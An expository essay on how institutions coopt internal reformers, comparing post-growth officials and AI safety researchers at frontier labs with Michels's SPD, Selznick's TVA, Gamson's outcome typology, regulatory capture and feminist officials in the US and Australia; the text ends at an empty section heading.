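# Cooptation of reformers inside institutions: post-growth officials and AI safety staff compared

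## What cooptation means and how to recognise it

A person who wants to change a powerful institution can press it from outside or take a job inside it. Outside, she can speak freely but has little part in decisions. A job gives her access to the documents, the meetings and the people who decide, but she must follow the institution's rules, draws its salary and lends her name to what it does. An economist who thinks rich countries should stop pursuing growth faces this choice when a finance ministry offers her a post. So does a researcher who fears that advanced AI could escape human control, when a company that builds such AI offers to hire her. Either may win real changes, but may also find years later that her presence has improved the institution's reputation without much changing its behaviour.

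Sociologists call this last outcome cooptation. An institution takes in its critics or their language and gains stability or legitimacy, but drops or dilutes their central demand. Philip Selznick's 1949 study of an American federal power agency established the term in sociology, though Robert Michels had worried about something similar in a socialist party decades before. Burchell and Cook's *CSR, Co-optation and Resistance* describes two ways later scholars extended the term. Some applied it to people, where an institution weakens its opponents' resistance by bringing them into its negotiations. Others applied it to issues, where an institution takes up a protest movement's cause without significantly changing its policy. The definition used here covers both.

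Several other things that happen to reformers can be mistaken for cooptation. Suppose an official wants her ministry to give up economic growth as its main target.

- If the ministry keeps the target but accepts a binding limit on carbon emissions that overrides it, she has a compromise. She got less than she asked for, and part of her demand now constrains the ministry.
- If she studies what falling tax revenue would do to hospitals and changes her mind, the ministry has persuaded her.
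- If the minister hears her out and refuses, she has simply lost. The ministry has gained nothing from her.
- If the ministry dismisses her, it loses whatever credit her presence brought, and she may be free to explain why she left.

A ministry would be coopting a post-growth official if it put her in charge of a new wellbeing unit, published a strategy in her vocabulary and went on writing budgets as before. It may also coopt her for several years and then dismiss her.

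### Post-growth, frontier labs and AI safety

Post-growth is a family of views that put human wellbeing within ecological limits ahead of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Some supporters want rich economies to deliberately use less energy and fewer materials. Others would stop treating growth as a goal, whether or not it continues. Some supporters work as officials in governments that remain committed to growth. In interviews, such officials have described a trade-off between winning wide support for their ideas and demanding enough change to matter.

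A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. They sell access to their models and compete to build better ones.

AI safety is the work of reducing serious harm from AI, including deliberate misuse and the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work happens inside the frontier labs, so those doing it are often employed by the companies whose products worry them. Some want better testing before release, while others want the whole field to slow down or stop, which is much harder to ask of an employer whose business depends on building the next model.

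### Gamson's two tests

The American sociologist William Gamson found a simple way to tell cooptation from winning and from losing. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 groups that had challenged some authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945, drawn at random from a list of hundreds. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) explains that the two answers combine into four outcomes.

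| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted by its opponents** | Full response | Cooptation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

Preemption is the least familiar of these. The authority grants some of what the group wanted and still refuses to deal with the group.

In *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, Abigail Fuller reports that 58 percent of the groups, or about 31, won acceptance, new advantages or both. The other 22 collapsed. Elsewhere Fuller reports that 49 percent, or 26 groups, won most or all of the advantages they sought, which includes both full response and preemption. That leaves about five groups that were coopted, meaning they won acceptance and nothing else, so on these numbers cooptation was much rarer than collapse.

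The worry may still be justified for employees, because Gamson's groups were outsiders who had to win acceptance. An employee has a form of it from her first day, with a desk and a title, so she can judge whether she is making progress only by the test of new advantages.

Gamson found that centralised groups with written rules and membership lists did better than loose ones. Fuller notes that when other sociologists later reanalysed his data, these features helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. She attributes this to such groups having an identifiable leader, so their opponents know whom to talk to.

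Giugni points out that Gamson made little use of the four outcomes in his own analysis, which mostly treated the two tests separately. Critics objected that trade unions made up too much of the sample, that one group's success might depend on another's, and that Gamson had not separated objective success from a group's own sense of it. Jack Goldstone, the sharpest critic, reanalysed the data and concluded that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that broad national crises mattered instead. Several other reanalyses supported Gamson. This dispute is mainly about what causes success, so the fourfold scheme is useful whichever side is right.

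Real cases can be hard to sort into the four boxes. Fuller gives the example of the Townsend Movement, which began in 1934 and demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or older, paid for by a sales tax. The movement failed by its own standard because it never won that payment. But it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave the elderly financial help and left them substantially better off.

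### Cooptation in stages

Gamson's scheme records the outcome of a challenge. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), Coy and Hedeen tried to describe the process of cooptation. They studied community mediation in the United States, a movement of the late 1970s that offered neighbours a way to settle disputes without the courts. Its advocates thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive to local needs, and they valued volunteers and local control. Over the next 25 years, mediation became steadily more entangled with the courts it had set out to replace.

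Coy and Hedeen drew four stages from this history, and Burchell and Cook summarise them. In the first, inception, a challenge emerges and people mobilise behind it. In the second, appropriation, the institution borrows the movement's language and methods, often redefining the terms, and invites activists to take part in its decisions, so that their work now serves the institution too. In the third, assimilation, the institution absorbs the individuals and their goals, and an independent challenge becomes difficult to keep up. In the fourth, regulation, the institution turns the activity into routine and writes the rules for it.

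Institutions can appropriate reformers' language without anyone changing jobs. Burchell and Cook review research on how companies and governments took up the vocabulary of environmentalism. Several scholars argue that "sustainable development" began as a radical call for social change and became a programme of piecemeal reform that does not change the economy's direction. A related doctrine, ecological modernisation, holds that economic development and environmental protection are far less opposed than earlier ecologists believed. Its critics reply that it hides the contradiction between protecting the environment and consuming ever more. Post-growth thinkers start from that contradiction, and they have already seen one set of environmental terms change meaning after officials adopted it.

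Coy and Hedeen wrote that the stages of cooptation rarely follow a linear sequence and that movements don't inevitably reach the last one. They broke the process into parts so that activists could see where the pressure comes from and resist it. Burchell and Cook go further, arguing that much of the literature treats cooptation as an almost inevitable result of engagement and gives little thought to whether movements can notice it and respond.

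### Regulatory capture

Research on government agencies describes a related problem, regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The influence runs in the opposite direction from cooptation, because outsiders change the institution, and they are usually richer than it is. But the pressures on a captured regulator resemble those on a coopted reformer, and a state body that examines AI models could suffer from both capture and cooptation.

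The older account is material, and economists associate it above all with George Stigler's 1971 work. *Ideas Learning and Reputation* (2022) groups Stigler with theorists who point to deliberate acts by private firms, such as lobbying, and derives the prediction that rules will be lax where firms have more resources for lobbying and closer relationships with policymakers. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak lists other channels: an agency may depend for its funds on the firms it regulates, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and individual regulators may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator, got part of its funding from fees paid by the banks it supervised and seems to have courted them by promising light treatment.

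Kwak thinks this account omits cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does without any thought of gain. He proposes that this happens because people more readily adopt the positions of those they regard as their own kind (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships).

The support for this comes largely from laboratory and field experiments. People sorted into groups on a trivial or random basis give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted others. In another experiment, some players received a "star" that they believed they had earned in a trivia quiz, though it was effectively awarded at random, and the other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. These experiments did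 not study regulators, so applying their results to banking agencies is an inference, which Kwak supports with circumstantial evidence. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials and lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution. When an executive mistook a man who worked for the institution's regulator for one of the visitors, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

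Kwak contrasts the banking agencies with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and expect to act on them. A reformer who joins a ministry or a lab looks more like the EPA recruit, but she spends every working day among the people whose minds she hopes to change, and she may well like and admire them. If she moderates her views after five years, she may not be able to tell whether she did so because of their arguments or their company, and so persuasion and cooptation are hardest to separate in cases like hers.

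### Why the charge needs a test

Almost anything an insider does can be read as a sign that the institution has coopted her. If it adopts her proposal, critics can say it has absorbed her language. If she says nothing in public, they can say it has silenced her, although she may be bound by the rules of her job or saving her influence for a more important dispute. If she accepts half of what she wanted, they can say she has diluted the demand. Because the charge fits success, silence and compromise equally well, none of them is a reason to believe it in a particular case.

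Scholars of capture have met the same problem. In the 1990s a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was under way, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest, which shielded the bank from Californian law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but Kwak's chapter accepts that the regulator may have read the statute honestly, and that the rule could plausibly be defended as a way to lower the cost of credit. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully conceded "the identification problem", which is that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

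Some scholars also object to the moral judgement in the concept of cooptation. According to *The inner struggle* (Guevara Fino, 2025), they think it holds activists to a standard of authenticity that has little to do with how activists experience political work. This objection is strong against anyone who concludes from a job title that a reformer has sold out, but weaker against a claim about what happened to a reformer's demand, because an observer can check that without judging anyone's sincerity.

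Five questions turn the charge into a claim of that kind.

1. What did the insiders ask for?
2. What did the institution give them?
3. How did their demand change?
4. What did the institution gain?
5. What happened when the demand met the institution's core aim?

The answer to the first question should come, where possible, from what people said before they joined or soon after, since people tend to remember their old ambitions as closer to what they achieved. It should also say whose demand it was. Fuller mentions a rape crisis centre where some staff saw their purpose as helping victims and others wanted to change a patriarchal society. A public grant for counselling would have been a clear victory to those who wanted to help victims, but might have looked like cooptation to the others.

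Gamson distinguishes acceptance from advantages won. Posts, budgets and invitations from the institution are forms of acceptance, while a rule that stops it from doing something it would otherwise have done is an advantage won. Officials' testimony about why they acted is a weak guide to whether a movement swayed them, because authorities are very reluctant to admit it. One historian who interviewed former officials about the Vietnam War protests decided not to ask them directly whether the protests had swayed them.

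A change in a reformer's demands is suspicious when nobody can explain it. An insider who has been persuaded can usually name the evidence that changed her mind, and that evidence should carry some weight with people outside the institution too. This test gives only a clue, because, as Kwak argues, identity and status can make it easier to adopt beliefs that also have good reasons behind them, so a coopted insider may be able to cite those reasons as well.

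An institution that coopts reformers might gain a better reputation, easier recruitment, quieter critics or a reason for lawmakers to leave it alone. Reformers who fail without giving the institution any such gain have been defeated, not coopted. The gain is weak evidence of cooptation by itself, though, because an institution that truly reforms will also gain a better reputation.

The last question matters most. A finance ministry can publish new indicators of wellbeing, and a lab can fund safety research, with little effect on growth or on the next model. Neither concession shows what the institution would do if it had to choose between the reformers' demands and its core aim. Gamson's data give some reason to expect it to resist. Groups that wanted to displace their opponents succeeded less often than groups that did not, and demanding that an institution give up its core aim comes close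 to displacement. If the institution yields on that aim and sacrifices something significant, the charge of cooptation fails, however comfortable the insiders' jobs are. If it has yielded on everything else but refuses on this, while still benefiting from the insiders' reputations, the charge is strong. Where no such conflict has arisen yet, the evidence cannot show whether the reformers have been coopted.

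## The founding studies of a socialist party and a federal power agency

For years the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) had promised to resist a war between Europe's governments, but when war came in August 1914, its deputies voted to fund it. Three years earlier, the sociologist Robert Michels had argued in *Political Parties* that the leaders of any large organisation come to put its survival ahead of its founding purpose. Michels had been an active member of the SPD until 1907 and once stood for parliament in a rural seat, where he won 8.5 percent of the vote.

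Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the world's first socialist party with a million members. It won a third of the national vote in 1912. Its members elected their leaders, and it promised to govern Germany just as democratically. If a small group of officials ruled even this party, it was hard to see how any organisation could avoid being ruled the same way.

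### How officials come to rule a party

Michels's argument starts with a party's size. Ten thousand members cannot meet as often as the party's business demands, and in 1911 a speaker could not have made himself heard by a crowd that large, so the members choose delegates. *Oligarchy*, a reprinted selection from his book, describes how hard some early movements tried to control their delegates. In the leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and he could negotiate over wages only after every member had signed a written authorization. Some English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

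These methods worked only while the job was simple. A delegate who must argue about labour law or public finance needs knowledge and practice, and a union that draws lots will sometimes send someone who has neither. The work also takes all day. In the SPD's early years its local agents kept their ordinary jobs and received, at most, a small temporary grant. Later the party paid full-time officials, and from 1906 it trained them at a school in Berlin. Michels counted 141 students for 1910–11. Of these, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. He noticed that students in this position tended to resent the party for educating them and then sending them back.

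Full-time officials soon have advantages that no ordinary member can match. Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, lists three: officials know things that members do not, they control the party's newspapers and can travel at its expense to put their case, and they are better at speaking, writing and running meetings.

Most members let this happen. Michels pictured the party as a pyramid, with its voters at the base. Local branches had one member for every 10 to 30 voters, fewer still came to meetings, and an executive of about six people was at the top. He thought most people grumbled but were glad to have someone else do the work. In some German branches the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and members rarely objected. Leaders could also threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies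 in the Italian parliament gave up their seats in a dispute with their own members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three, which left the deputies stronger than before.

Meanwhile, a metalworker who becomes a party secretary comes to depend on the party for his salary, his office and a social standing closer to a shopkeeper's than to a metalworker's. His children may never see a factory floor. Drochon stresses that Michels did not accuse such people of corruption. They meant well, but they came to identify the cause with the organisation that employed them, and the party, in Michels's phrase, "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation's own survival or growth replaces its original purpose.

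The process is hard to notice from inside because each step can be reasonable. The German government had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, so an official had reason to fear another ban. He could sincerely believe that losing the party's newspapers and treasury would hurt workers more than calling off one strike, and he might be right. But if he reasons this way every time, the party will never risk itself, even for the revolution it was saving its strength for. Michels thought this happened in the war, when a party that existed to win control of the state would not oppose the state because doing so might destroy the party.

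Michels also described something very like cooptation inside the SPD. Party and trade union leaders at first disliked the Young Socialists, an independent youth movement, but took charge of it when they saw they could not suppress it. They founded a central committee with four members each from the party executive, the unions and the Young Socialists, so the party and the unions together could outvote the Young Socialists two to one.

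### Objections to the iron law

"Who says organization, says oligarchy" was Michels's summary of his theory, and the sentence made it famous as the iron law of oligarchy. In the German original, he claimed only that organisation brings a tendency to oligarchy.

The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, raised the most damaging objection in a letter of December 1910. Michels had assumed that the workers wanted revolution and that their leaders were holding them back. Weber doubted that the interests of leaders and members had to diverge. Many members seem to have preferred higher wages and better conditions to an uprising, and the party won them welfare benefits. If so, its officials moderated the programme because they were listening to the members. The vote of 1914 fits this account as well as Michels's, since many ordinary members also backed the war once it had begun.

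Weber also objected to the idea that power runs only from officials to members. A shoemaker has power over his customers because he knows how to make boots, but they also have power over him because they pay. Party members likewise had power over officials because they paid the subscriptions and cast the votes. Michels may have underrated the members' power because of where he lived. His local branch in Marburg, a university town, had many small craftsmen and printing workers who looked up to educated men like him, while workers in Berlin were more defiant.

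Juan Linz's encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* also points out that Michels relied mainly on his own experience, newspapers and other people's books, and seldom analysed them systematically. Linz finds ten different things Michels called oligarchy, among them the rise of professional leaders, the centralisation of authority, the displacement of goals and the cooptation of opponents. An organisation can have one of these without the rest. A party whose members never vote might still pursue its original aims fiercely, as Lenin's Bolsheviks did.

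### Unions that broke the pattern

Two studies of American unions test different halves of the theory. The first, *Union Democracy* (1956), is about whether a small group must end up in control. In it, Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined the International Typographical Union, a printers' union. Two parties had competed for its national offices for more than fifty years, and sitting presidents sometimes lost.

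Lipset and his colleagues traced this partly to the printers' working lives. Printers had good wages and high status among manual workers, so an officer who lost an election could return to the print shop without losing much of either. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, and an opposition could organise through these friendships and clubs because the union's leaders did not run them. The local unions were also older than the national union and guarded their independence.

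The printers' union refutes an iron law, because one lasting exception is enough, but it supports much of Michels's reasoning. Linz notes that leaders of most working-class organisations find it hard to go back to the factory. The printers' union lacked that pressure, and its politics turned out differently. Researchers found what Michels would have expected in other organisations, even some where they might not have expected it themselves. The American Baptist Convention, for example, officially upheld the independence of its local churches, but a 1959 study found that power had drifted to its central staff as the organisation grew.

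Dimick, in *Revitalizing Union Democracy*, argues that oligarchy in American unions depends on the country's labour law and would weaken under different law. The history of the United Auto Workers offers some support. According to ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*, a single faction controlled that union for more than seventy years. In 2020 the union settled a criminal complaint with the Justice Department, which led to a referendum in which 64 percent chose to elect the top officers directly. The members then promptly voted the old faction out, so they had apparently been less content with their leaders than the faction's long rule suggested.

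The second study, Voss and Sherman's *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy* (2000), is about whether an organisation can recover an ambition it has lost. Scholars had long treated American unions as the standard example of Michels's law and did not expect them to take up radical goals and tactics, but in the 1990s some did. The two sociologists studied 14 local unions in northern California, which belonged to three national unions, and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. Most locals spent their effort on what Americans call servicing, which means negotiating contracts for existing members and handling their complaints. Voss and Sherman looked for locals that had shifted staff and money towards recruiting new workers and had taken up tactics such as public campaigns against companies and alliances with community groups.

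About a third of the locals had made the change. Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, attributes the others' failure to change to members who wanted the services they were used to and staff who feared losing power or even their jobs. In the locals that changed fully, a crisis had brought in new leaders, at least half the staff came from outside the membership, almost all of whom had worked in other social movements, and the national union supplied trained organisers and money. Voss concludes that change required all three conditions. The pattern is well supported but not proven to be a general rule, because the study covered only 14 locals and only four or five of them changed fully.

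The revived unions are still encouraging for reformers who take jobs inside institutions, because the people who changed them were largely paid staff from elsewhere. But in some cases the national union had used the crisis to take control of the local and install the new leaders. These unions therefore cast doubt on Michels's claim about goals but give little support to his hopes about democracy. The printers' union is close to the reverse case, with lively elections and fairly conventional aims. A reformer who wants her institution to become bolder cannot assume that more internal democracy will make it so, and may need help from someone at the top.

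### What the Tennessee Valley Authority needed

Michels explained how an organisation's own officials change it, and Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) showed how outsiders can change it when it needs their support. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as part of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Its job was to control floods, open the river to shipping, sell cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor, badly eroded region covering parts of seven southern states. Selznick studied the agency from the inside in the early 1940s.

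The TVA had strong enemies. Private power companies, which could not match its prices, fought it in court until 1939. Many southerners distrusted a federal agency that bought farmland and moved families to make room for reservoirs. The agency also had nobody in the counties to persuade farmers to use the phosphate fertiliser it made at a former munitions plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama.

The land-grant colleges, the states' public agricultural colleges, could help with both. Their extension services already had agents across the valley advising farmers county by county. The agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which lobbied mostly for better-off commercial farmers and had many allies in Congress. From 1934 the TVA paid the colleges to run most of its farm programme. Extension agents helped choose the farmers who would try the fertiliser, and these farmers got it almost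 free in return for following a plan and letting their neighbours see the results.

The colleges also had an ally on the TVA's board. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee. He took charge of agriculture, and his department recruited heavily from the extension services. The TVA paid the department's staff, but in Selznick's account they went on defending the colleges' interests inside the agency.

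TVA leaders called their approach "grass roots" and argued that, as a matter of principle, a federal agency should work through the institutions local people already had. Selznick accepted that many of them believed this, but argued that the doctrine also protected the agency. It made dependence on the colleges look like respect for democracy and discouraged anyone from asking which local people the colleges represented.

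### What the agency gave up

Selznick found that the farm group's influence spread well beyond fertiliser, with its clearest victory over land purchases. At first the TVA bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs so that the public would own the shore and the agency could use it for conservation, forestry and recreation. The farm group objected to taking productive land out of private hands, and after long internal arguments the board cut its purchases to little more than the reservoirs required. Public ownership of land had been one of the more radical parts of the original project.

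The TVA also sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies. The federal Soil Conservation Service worked directly with farmers elsewhere in the country, and the colleges saw it as a rival. TVA agriculturists tried to keep it out of the valley, even though fighting erosion was part of the TVA's own purpose. They were also unfriendly to the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and other poor farmers. The TVA ran its farm programme through the white colleges and left out the region's Black ones. The TVA had set out to help a poor region, but it gave control of its farm policy to people who mainly served the most prosperous farmers.

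In return, the TVA got a working farm programme and valuable friends in Washington, who could defend it when politicians attacked its independence. The directors may have gained more than they lost, because electricity was their main business. In 1959, a decade after Selznick's book, the agency spent $186.7 million running its power programme and $28.7 million on everything else. Selznick could not show what would have happened if the board had refused the colleges. The power companies had lost their main court battles by the end of the 1930s, so the agency might have survived with a bolder land policy.

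### Formal and informal cooptation

Selznick defined cooptation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The TVA did this in two different ways.

The TVA's dealings with the colleges were informal cooptation, in which an institution quietly yields real influence over policy to a group strong enough to threaten it. The colleges did not need seats on a committee, because they already had the county agents, the lobby and a director. An institution has reason to hide such an arrangement. If the TVA had admitted that one interest group controlled its farm policy, it could hardly have gone on claiming to act for the whole valley.

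Formal cooptation gives outsiders visible posts or a share of administration without real power. Selznick found it in the local bodies that the TVA and the extension services organised, such as electricity cooperatives and county farmers' associations that handled fertiliser. By 1949 the farmers' associations served 115 of the valley's 125 counties. Farmers joined, elected officers and did much of the work, but county agents and TVA staff usually decided what the work would be. The associations gave the agency a cheap way to reach thousands of farms and evidence that ordinary people took part. Michels's Young Socialists, with their four seats out of twelve, were in much the same position.

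Only informal cooptation changed the TVA itself. The farmers' associations could have disappeared without affecting its land policy, while the colleges turned the agency away from some of its original aims. On Gamson's two tests, both groups won acceptance, but the associations gained little else, while the colleges also won new advantages, which he would have called a full response. It would therefore be misleading to call the colleges victims of cooptation. The losers were people already inside the TVA, including foresters, planners and others who had joined to conserve land and found that the agency needed the colleges' support more than theirs.

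### Colignon's challenge

Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) re-examines Selznick's book and follows the TVA from its origins in the munitions plant to its position as the largest electric utility in the United States. Selznick treated the TVA much like an organism adapting to a hostile environment. Colignon instead argues that the conflicts of the New Deal, the politics of rival policy networks and "ruthless domination" shaped the agency.

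Some well-known facts favour an account of this kind. Harcourt Morgan sat on the board from its first meeting in 1933, so he was not added as a concession to a threatening farm lobby. He and David Lilienthal, the director in charge of electricity, repeatedly outvoted the chairman, Arthur Morgan (no relation), an engineer with large plans for remaking the valley's economy and society. Roosevelt removed the chairman in 1938. Lilienthal had a free hand with power, and Harcourt Morgan with farming. On this reading, two directors each got the part of the agency they wanted and the third lost, rather than the TVA as a whole giving up its land policy to protect itself.

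The two readings give the same account of who ended up running the farm programme but different explanations of why, and a reformer's options depend on which is right. If an institution makes concessions because its survival requires them, she can only try to change what it needs. If particular people made concessions in order to beat their rivals, different allies on the board might have produced a different policy. Selznick's own evidence is quite consistent with the second explanation, since it shows the TVA's agriculturists fighting hard for their side from inside the agency.

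### What each theory predicts for a reformer on the payroll

Michels would expect a reformer to become better at her job and less willing to endanger the institution. After ten years she knows how it makes decisions, her colleagues rely on her and her income depends on it. She will probably say, sincerely, that her goals haven't changed, but she will more often conclude that now is the wrong time to press for them. The prediction is strongest where she has no comparable job to go to and nobody outside can remove her. It is weaker for someone who, like the printers' officers, could leave without losing much. Researchers could test it by comparing how long-serving insiders and recent recruits who started with the same views respond to proposals that would seriously harm their employer.

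Michels's theory needs adjusting before it applies to a government or a company. The SPD existed to bring about socialism, so it had a radical goal to lose, whereas a finance ministry never had the goal of ending economic growth. A post-growth official there may change in the way he describes, but the ministry has not abandoned its own purpose by ignoring hers. Reformers who founded their own company, as Anthropic's founders did, are closer to the SPD's case.

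In Selznick's theory, what a reformer gets depends on how much the institution would lose if she and her allies withdrew their support. If it would lose little, he would expect it to offer her a title, a committee and a lot of administrative work. If it would lose a lot, because they have rare skills or powerful friends outside, he would expect it to give them real control over something, most readily over work that its leaders value less than their main business. She might then win a great deal on her own subject and still have no say over the policy that worries her most. If the institution makes a bargain with someone stronger, she might also lose ground she thought was safe, as the TVA's conservationists did.

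Selznick also argues that institutions advertise formal cooptation and keep informal cooptation quiet. A reformer with a prominent post may therefore have much less influence on policy than one whom nobody outside the institution has heard of.

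## Feminist officials and gay employees who changed their institutions

In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The commission had ruled that newspapers could list jobs for men and jobs for women in separate columns. The caption credited the protest to the National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group then about a year old, but didn't mention that Eastwood was a government lawyer. Many of the other planners and picketers also had federal jobs, at places such as the Department of Justice, the Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency.

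In *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010), the political scientist Lee Ann Banaszak argues that feminist officials belonged to the women's movement from its start. Most scholars had treated social movements as outsiders to government and these officials as, at best, their allies. Banaszak argues that scholars who overlook the officials' early membership exaggerate how often institutions coopt movements.

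### Feminists in the American federal government

Banaszak interviewed 40 feminists who had held senior federal jobs between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations, and searched archives for records of what they had done. Petra Ahrens (2013) explains in a German review of the book that each had to have been active in the women's movement over a sustained period, which Banaszak confirmed from documents or from two other activists. Seventy percent had entered government between 1961 and 1981. According to Jo Freeman's 2010 review, 63 percent had a postgraduate degree and only ten percent were not white. Two-thirds had worked in an office devoted to women's policy, but others pursued feminist aims from jobs that officially had nothing to do with women.

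Laure Bereni (2011), in *The unobtrusive action of femocrats*, recounts Banaszak's finding that a small network of feminist officials was crucial to starting NOW in 1966. The officials knew one another from professional women's associations and a presidential commission, and they had information, contacts and materials that a new group would otherwise have lacked.

Most of them were lawyers, and they also used their legal training. Congress had banned sex discrimination in employment in 1964, but courts still had to decide what the ban meant. The officials could not appear in court against employers on a private plaintiff's behalf, so they picked promising issues, referred women with good cases to outside attorneys and wrote the briefs themselves. Freeman credits this hidden work with shaping many early decisions. Some officials also passed information to feminist groups, and a few arranged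 for those groups to protest against their own agencies. Many marched in demonstrations as private citizens, though others stayed away because they feared their supervisors.

Haas (2011), in another review of the book, names three areas where the insiders shaped policy: equal employment, foreign aid for women, and equality in education, particularly Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money. The preparation for Title IX began years earlier. Bunk's *Fifty years ago these feminist networks made Title IX possible* describes how Esther Peterson, a senior Labor Department official, and a network of advocates pressed President Johnson to protect women under an order that already barred federal contractors from discriminating by race. He signed the change in 1967. Because the order covered universities, women were able to file hundreds of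 complaints against them.

These were real advantages by Gamson's second test, because they ended existing practices by employers and universities. Not all the women who won them had become moderates. About a third told Banaszak that they sought radical change and saw the oppression of women as connected to class and race. Some had become activists only after joining the government, the reverse of what Michels would have predicted.

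The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was openly hostile to abortion rights and workplace equality, and it forced many feminists out. Those who remained dropped the most exposed issues for a time and worked on others that their superiors watched less closely. They could still award grants and improve rules in small ways, and some gave outside groups arguments against policies the officials were supposed to defend.

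These interviews are strong evidence that an insider can keep her commitments for decades, but they don't show how many do, because Banaszak chose people for their sustained activism. A feminist who joined a department in 1968 and had lost interest by 1975 would probably not have qualified, and former colleagues would have had little reason to recommend her. Ahrens adds that the book's criteria for who counts as radical are unclear. The officials who became activists late don't resolve the question of how many keep their commitments, because the worry about cooptation mainly concerns people who arrive with strong views and lose them.

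Freeman, who had written about the movement since the 1970s, also gives the outsiders more of the credit. She argues that Congress passed so many laws for women in the early 1970s because a mass movement had made the demand visible. In her view, the insiders then used their positions to write the laws and the regulations to implement them. This is compatible with Banaszak's account of the 1960s. A few officials helped create an outside movement, and a few years later that movement gave them far more power than they had at the start.

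### Australia's femocrats

While the American officials often hid what they were doing, the Australian government invited feminists in and gave them titles. In 1973 the Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam, appointed Elizabeth Reid as his adviser on women's affairs. Reid saw the offer as a challenge that the women's movement should accept, but many in Women's Liberation, its revolutionary wing, disagreed. According to BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra publication, they saw working inside a patriarchal state as close to sleeping with the enemy.

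Australians called the feminist women who took government jobs "femocrats", from "feminist" and "bureaucrat". Hester Eisenstein, who had been one in New South Wales, wrote a history of them, *Inside Agitators* (1996). She credits them with making child care and domestic violence part of mainstream politics.

Marian Sawer's *Australia: The Fall of the Femocrat* (2007) describes an office in the prime minister's department that checked proposals from across the government for their effect on women, and smaller units that did similar work in other departments. The Women's Electoral Lobby, an outside group, helped design this system and kept pressing for it while some of its members took the jobs. From 1984 the federal government published an analysis of how its budget affected women, which other countries copied. It also paid for refuges, rape crisis centres and women's health services. Sawer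 cites a comparison of 36 democracies that found Australia and Canada had the most comprehensive policies on violence against women, and attributed this to a strong movement and effective government offices working at the same time.

Critics on the left were more skeptical. Green Left's *and ain't i a woman?* reports political scientist Verity Burgmann's view that the government had coopted the movement's leaders and handed out a few concessions. Eisenstein herself asked whom the femocrats represented. In a 2016 interview with the French magazine *Ballast*, she said that the issues white women brought to the government were very different from the needs of Aboriginal women and of migrants who did not speak English.

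A harder test came in 1996, when John Howard's conservative government took office promising to govern "for the mainstream". In its first year it cut the human rights commission's budget by 40 percent and cut the budget of the central women's office by about as much. It left the post of Sex Discrimination Commissioner empty for 14 months and quietly closed women's units across the departments. In 2004 it moved the central women's office from the prime minister's department to the department for family services.

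The government justified the closures by citing "gender mainstreaming", a feminist term that the United Nations had promoted. It meant that every department should consider how its policies affected women. Ministers argued that this made specialist units unnecessary, but they gave other officials little training to take over the work. This seems to fit what Coy and Hedeen call appropriation.

Most of what happened to the femocrats looks more like defeat than cooptation, because the Howard government did not want their approval and gained little from their reputation. Sawer partly blames free-market ideas and new styles of public management, but she thinks changes in the women's movement contributed most directly. By the 1990s the movement no longer drew large crowds, and ministers found they could abolish an office without losing votes.

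The femocrats had tried to sustain a movement outside government, partly by funding it. Their grants helped immigrant women, among others, to form national organisations, but also left many groups dependent on the government they were supposed to pressure. One national coalition lost its grant after it coordinated a critical report to the United Nations in 1997. Two years later the government replaced general funding for women's organisations with funding for three national secretariats, which had to notify it before commenting publicly. In Selznick's terms, the secretariats were a clear case of formal cooptation.

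### Gay and lesbian employees in large companies

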